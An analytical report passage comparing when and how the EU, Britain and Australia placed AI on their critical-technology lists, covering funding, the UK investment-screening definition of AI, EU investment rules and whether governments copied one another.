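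The group had also commissioned a survey of about 2,500 people in five EU countries. More than 95% had heard of AI, but respondents viewed its effects less favourably than those of new materials and nanotechnology. Their priorities for EU funding were nanotechnology and materials, biotechnology, and one of the two additions, security and connectivity. AI, the other addition, was not among them.

The EU followed the group's advice on AI. Horizon Europe, the research programme that began in 2021, has a separate heading for AI and robotics, and the Commission planned to spend about €1 billion a year on AI from this and a second programme. This came nine years after a deep-learning system won the ImageNet contest. The delay was partly due to the EU's seven-year budgets, because a technology left out of one programme may have to wait years for the next.

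### Ten areas, four of them urgent

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (October 2023) lists technologies that could harm the EU's economic security if they leaked to rivals or if Europe depended too much on others for them. It sets three criteria: how far a technology could transform other sectors, whether it has both civil and military uses, and whether people could misuse it to violate human rights.

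Ten areas met these criteria. The Commission considered four of them most likely to present sensitive and immediate risks: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. It asked member states to assess these four jointly by the end of the year, which left them less than three months.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) gives these examples under AI:

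- high-performance computing
- cloud and edge computing ("edge" means processing data near where a device collects it)
- data analytics
- computer vision, language processing and object recognition

Two of the four lines describe equipment that AI runs on, and object recognition is usually a part of computer vision. The examples all mattered in 2023, but by then it took no foresight to list them. They do not include generative AI, foundation models or language models, although ChatGPT had been available for ten months. The Commission almost certainly knew about these technologies, because it was then negotiating with member states and the European Parliament over how the EU's AI Act should treat foundation models. The officials who drafted the annex probably worked with older categories and thought "language processing" was enough. They also described the examples as likely starting points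 for the assessments rather than a complete set.

This list is unusual in having a human rights criterion, which gave the Commission a reason for listing AI that does not appear in the American lists. The criterion probably also explains why the list mentions object recognition separately, since police can use the technique to follow people through a city.

The Commission promised no action. It wrote that it was too early to say which instruments it or the member states would use, and that how secret the final assessments would be depended on their contents. Its caution was sensible at that stage, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to compare the assessments with later events.

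### Britain's eight great technologies

The British government announced funding for "eight great technologies" late in 2012, a few weeks after the ImageNet contest. David Willetts, then science minister, explained in *Eight Great Technologies* (2013) that he wanted fields in which science was advancing, Britain had a distinctive strength, and commercial uses were beginning to appear. The eight were big data and energy-efficient computing, satellites, robotics and autonomous systems, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine, farming science, advanced materials, and energy storage.

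AI was not one of the eight technologies, but two of them, big data and robotics and autonomous systems, are close to it. According to the UK government's *£600 million funding boost for science and research*, big data received £189 million, almost a third of the £600 million, and robotics and autonomous systems received £35 million.

Willetts expected scientists to make their next discoveries by finding patterns in huge collections of data. That was a good forecast of much of what machine learning has since done for biology and weather prediction. He also predicted that robots able to learn and make decisions without human control would revolutionise the economy and society within 20 years. This forecast is not due until 2033. He expected cars to progress gradually, at first freeing drivers for 15 or 30 minutes at a time on motorways. Britain approved a hands-free system for motorways in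 2023, but drivers still had to watch the road, so it did not really free up their time.

Choosing big data over AI was reasonable on the evidence of 2012, but Britain had a better indication of AI's potential than most countries did. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 to build general-purpose learning programs, and Google bought it in January 2014. Naming AI on a British list in 2013 might not have kept the company British-owned, since £600 million spread across eight fields could not have competed with Google's budget.

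Unlike most ministers, Willetts named a date, 24 January 2023, on which people should judge his list. His own assessment, *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on*, came out six months late. In it he concedes that he had been too hopeful about Britain's advantage in clever software that would need less energy, as the volume of data and raw computing power had turned out to matter more. He also admits that researchers still struggled to access health service data, which he had considered one of the country's great assets.

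The concession about software may go slightly too far. DeepSeek's V3 showed how much efficient methods could save, so Willetts was right that they would be valuable, but he was wrong to expect them to give Britain a lead.

Willetts's assessment also shows why forecasters should not be the only ones to judge their own forecasts. When he reconstructs the reasoning behind the list, he puts "AI and big data" first among the digital technologies. The corresponding item in 2013 was "big data" and energy-efficient computing. Willetts says his version of the argument is only rough, and he probably did not mean to mislead anyone. But a reader of only the later account would think the government had named AI ten years earlier.

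### From big data to AI

AI first appeared under its own name in Britain's industrial strategy of November 2017, which made "AI and Data" one of four "grand challenges". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies* (2024) compares this strategy with the other British lists of the decade. All of them include some form of AI, data or digital technology. Space and farming science do not appear after 2013, and robotics and advanced materials do not appear after 2021.

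The 2021 Innovation Strategy used the most elaborate method. Officials scored about 300 technologies, combined them into 37 broader ones, and ranked the best 25 by research strength. They then ranked the top ten by business strength, using the formula

score = 0.4 × companies + 0.3 × money invested + 0.3 × number of investments.

Suppose technology A scores 50 for companies and 90 on both investment measures, while technology B scores 80 for companies and 50 on the others. A gets 20 + 27 + 27 = 74 and B gets 32 + 15 + 15 = 62. A technology that investors like can therefore outscore one with a much larger industry. Because 60% of the score depends on investors' enthusiasm, fashion can still influence the results, even though the numbers look more objective than a committee's opinion. The National Academy of Engineering had noticed the same problem in American lists 30 years earlier. The method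 produced seven "technology families", one of them "AI, Digital and Advanced Computing".

In March 2023 the UK government cut its list of critical technologies to five: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Officials had assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023). The department defined AI as machines that perform tasks normally done by human intelligence, "especially when the machines learn from data". It listed no subfields of AI, but its plans for early action include helping the public sector to use "Large Language Models" while managing the risks.

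According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the announcement came with a total of £250 million for AI, quantum technology and engineering biology. The department promised to review the list every year but to set a high bar for changes. A newer version of the UK government's framework still lists the same five technologies, with telecommunications renamed "advanced connectivity".

The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* of June 2025 adds cyber security to the list, making six "frontier technologies". AI is again a single entry, and the plan's examples of its use are discovering drugs, summarising legal documents and serving customers through virtual assistants. The last two are typical uses of language models, so the description by then matched products already on the market.

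Funding had also grown, with the plan including more than £2 billion for AI. Of this, £1 billion is to expand public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. A year later, the UK government reported in an update to the plan that its research funding agency had allocated nearly £4 billion to the six technologies. The emphasis on expanding computing capacity is nearly the opposite of the 2013 hope that clever software would reduce the need for it.

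Only two of the eight technologies of 2013 have a clear successor among the six of 2025. AI succeeded big data, and engineering biology succeeded synthetic biology. Small satellites became a large business and batteries became essential to cars and power grids, so absence from the later list does not show that a technology failed. Ministers dropped some fields because their own aims had changed, and the Royal Academy of Engineering notes that a change of government often brings new priorities. Robotics is the most questionable omission. Experts the Academy convened in July 2024 wanted it back on the list, partly because it complements the government's support for AI.

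### Australia's two lists

Australia published its list of 63 technologies in November 2021. One of its seven categories, "AI, computing and communications", included machine learning (with neural networks and deep learning), natural language processing, and AI algorithms together with the chips that speed them up. The government also chose nine technologies, including AI, for immediate attention.

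The current list, from May 2023, replaces the 63 technologies with seven broad fields, and AI now has its own field. The examples under it are largely those of 2021 and do not name language models or generative AI, probably because the industry department asked for public comments in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The department had almost six months after ChatGPT's release to add them, but officials may reasonably have hesitated to add a technology on which nobody had commented.

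Australia's 2021 list included "natural language processing", a useful forecast made a year before ChatGPT. But an Australian investor would have found it among 63 entries, which covered technologies as different as vaccines and hydrogen.

The Australian government committed some money to technologies on its 2023 list. The budget of the same month included about A$101 million over five years to help businesses use quantum technology and AI. The government had also set aside A$1 billion for critical technologies within a A$15 billion fund for rebuilding Australian industry, though this money was for loans and investments rather than research grants.

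Australia regulates critical technologies, although the department has promised not to use its list for regulation. Since April 2024 the government has been able to refuse some visas, including those of research students, if it sees an unreasonable risk that the applicant will pass on critical technology. A separate legal instrument specifies which technologies count, so the department has kept its promise, but the effect on a foreign student of machine learning may be the same.

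### When each government named AI

The table gives the earliest official entry for AI as a separate area, the earliest mention of generative or language models, and the lead time for each.

| Government | AI named | Lead time to ImageNet contest | Lead time to ChatGPT | Generative or language models named | Lead time to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2017, as "AI and Data" | −5 years | +5 years | March 2023 | −3 months |
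| European Union | March 2019, in its investment screening law | −6½ years | +3 years 8 months | Not on the list of October 2023 | Worse than −10 months |
| Australia | May 2023 | −10½ years | −6 months | Not on the list of May 2023 | Worse than −6 months |

The table understates Australia's lead time, because Australia had already listed AI as part of a wider category 18 months before the entry used there. That earlier listing came one year before ChatGPT.

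Britain named language models 11 months before the White House added them to its list. But Britain mentioned them in a set of tasks for the public sector, not as a subfield that officials had selected after comparing it with others. The mention also required little foresight, since the government published it when ChatGPT was already in the news every day.

None of the three governments named AI before deep learning had proved successful. The European and British entries of 2017 to 2019 came soon after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's AI plan of July 2017, one or both of which may have prompted them.

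### What the British law counts as AI

Investment screening is the main legal use of such lists in these countries. In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire certain companies in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A deal that needs approval but does not get it is void, so companies have to know exactly how the law defines AI.

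The government's first draft, in November 2020, would have covered a large part of the economy, because so many companies use some form of machine learning. After companies complained, it limited the duty to notify to three uses. The regulations now describe AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do all of the following: perceive its surroundings through data, interpret data in a way designed to approximate human cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. A buyer must notify only if the company researches, develops or produces something that uses such technology for

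- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security.

The buyer's share of the company's capital or votes must also rise above 25%, 50% or 75%. The table applies the rules to four invented deals.

| Purchase | Compulsory notification under the AI definition? |
|---|---|
| 30% of a company whose software tracks ships in satellite pictures | Yes, because it tracks objects |
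| 30% of a company whose language model summarises contracts | No, because this is none of the three uses |
| 20% of a company whose AI detects intruders in computer networks | No, because the share is too small |
| 60% of the contracts company, after it starts to sell a tool that finds security flaws | Yes, because the tool is for cyber security |

The government can still review the second and third deals for up to five years after completion if it suspects a risk. This power covers purchases of ideas and equipment as well as companies. The government first used the Act to prohibit a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a company in Beijing.

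In the year to March 2025 the UK government received 1,143 notifications across all the areas, examined 56 deals in depth and issued 17 final orders, most of which allowed the deal under conditions. Most notifications therefore concern harmless deals. Clear rules have this effect because hostile buyers could learn what to avoid from a definition narrow enough to catch only dangerous deals.

Limiting the definition of AI to three uses made sense in 2021, when most AI programs did one job, but it suits foundation models less well. A developer may intend a general model for office work, while its customers use it to identify people in photographs or find flaws in software. By 2026 the leading models were very good at finding such flaws. A developer that trains and sells a model partly for that purpose probably falls under the cyber security heading, but the case is less clear for one that merely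 knows its customers use the model that way. The definition also has no threshold for computing power or ability, which would cover the most capable models more directly.

In July 2025 the British government consulted on revising several of the 17 definitions, including the one for AI, and proposed giving semiconductors an area of their own. Regular revision matters more for a legal definition than for a list that only guides investors, such as Australia's, because an outdated definition may let a buyer acquire a sensitive company without notifying the government.

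### European rules on money coming in and going out

In the EU, member states decide whether to block a foreign investment. A regulation of March 2019 gives them a common list of factors to consider, among them the effects on critical technologies "including artificial intelligence", robotics, semiconductors and quantum technology. The regulation has no definition of AI comparable to the British one. Member states must tell one another and the Commission about the investments they screen, and the Commission can give an opinion but cannot veto an investment.

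The regulation did not require member states to screen investments. A foreign buyer could therefore choose a country without screening and acquire a company there that also did business elsewhere in the EU. The Commission proposed stricter rules in January 2024, and negotiators for the member states and the Parliament reached agreement in December 2025. The agreement requires every member state to screen investments in a minimum set of sectors that includes AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors.

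This gives three of the four urgent areas of 2023 a firmer legal role. The Commission said in 2023 that its list did not prejudge the use of any instrument, but within a few months it proposed one that drew heavily on the list. Companies are therefore right to treat a list as a sign of possible future rules, whatever its publisher says about it.

The Commission's recommendation of 15 January 2025 on outward investment covers the same three technologies (semiconductors, AI and quantum) but not biotechnology. The Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments in these technologies outside the EU since the start of 2021, and to report in full by 30 June 2026. The review covers takeovers, joint ventures, new factories and venture capital, because a European investor may pass on expertise along with money.

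The recommendation is not binding and gives nobody the power to stop an investment. The United States had begun to ban some investments in Chinese AI two weeks earlier. The European approach is slower, but it collects evidence first. Nobody knew how much European money was going into sensitive technologies abroad, and if the amount turns out to be small, a ban would achieve little.

### Did governments copy one another?

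European and British officials have been fairly open about looking at other countries' choices. In 2009 the Commission supported its list by noting that China, Japan and the United States were also concentrating on enabling technologies. The 2018 group cited three governments' choices for its new entries and relied on foresight studies from France, Germany, Finland and Russia for the existing six. It also used a list of 40 technologies that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had compiled from several national exercises, so the same French or Finnish opinion may have counted twice.

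"International comparison" was one of Britain's eight criteria in 2023, and officials planned to consider "other nations' postures" when deciding what to do about each technology. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends giving such comparisons a key role in future. Britain and Australia also have a practical reason to agree with the United States, because the three countries have worked together on military AI and quantum technology under the AUKUS defence agreement since 2022.

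A government can consult another country's list without copying it. It may list AI because China has done so and it fears falling behind China. That is a sensible reaction, but it adds no new evidence that AI will matter. Officials in different countries also read the same research and news, so after AlphaGo and ChatGPT they could all have listed AI without seeing anyone else's list.

The lists published by the White House in 2022, Australia in May 2023 and the European Commission in October 2023 did not name language models. All three used older headings that could cover them, such as deep learning or language processing. Shared omissions are stronger evidence of a common source than shared successes. These headings are too common in textbooks to prove that anyone copied, but they suggest that the compilers drew on the same stock of categories.

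Some choices also suggest independent judgement. The Commission uses a human rights criterion of its own. In 2013 Britain gave big data more money than any of the other seven technologies on its list, at a time when no comparable list put big data first. In 2023 it dropped robotics, while the EU and Australia kept it. Choices like these are better evidence of a government's foresight than its decision to include AI.

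A standard formula from statistics shows how much copying or shared information reduces the value of agreement. If n lists are equally reliable, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent lists. With no correlation, six lists count as six. With r = 0.2 they count as three, and with r = 0.5 as only 1.7. Nobody has measured r for critical-technology lists, and it probably differs between technologies. It is likely to be high for AI, because the important events were public and every government was watching the same few companies. The agreement of six governments on AI may therefore deserve little more weight than the opinion of two.
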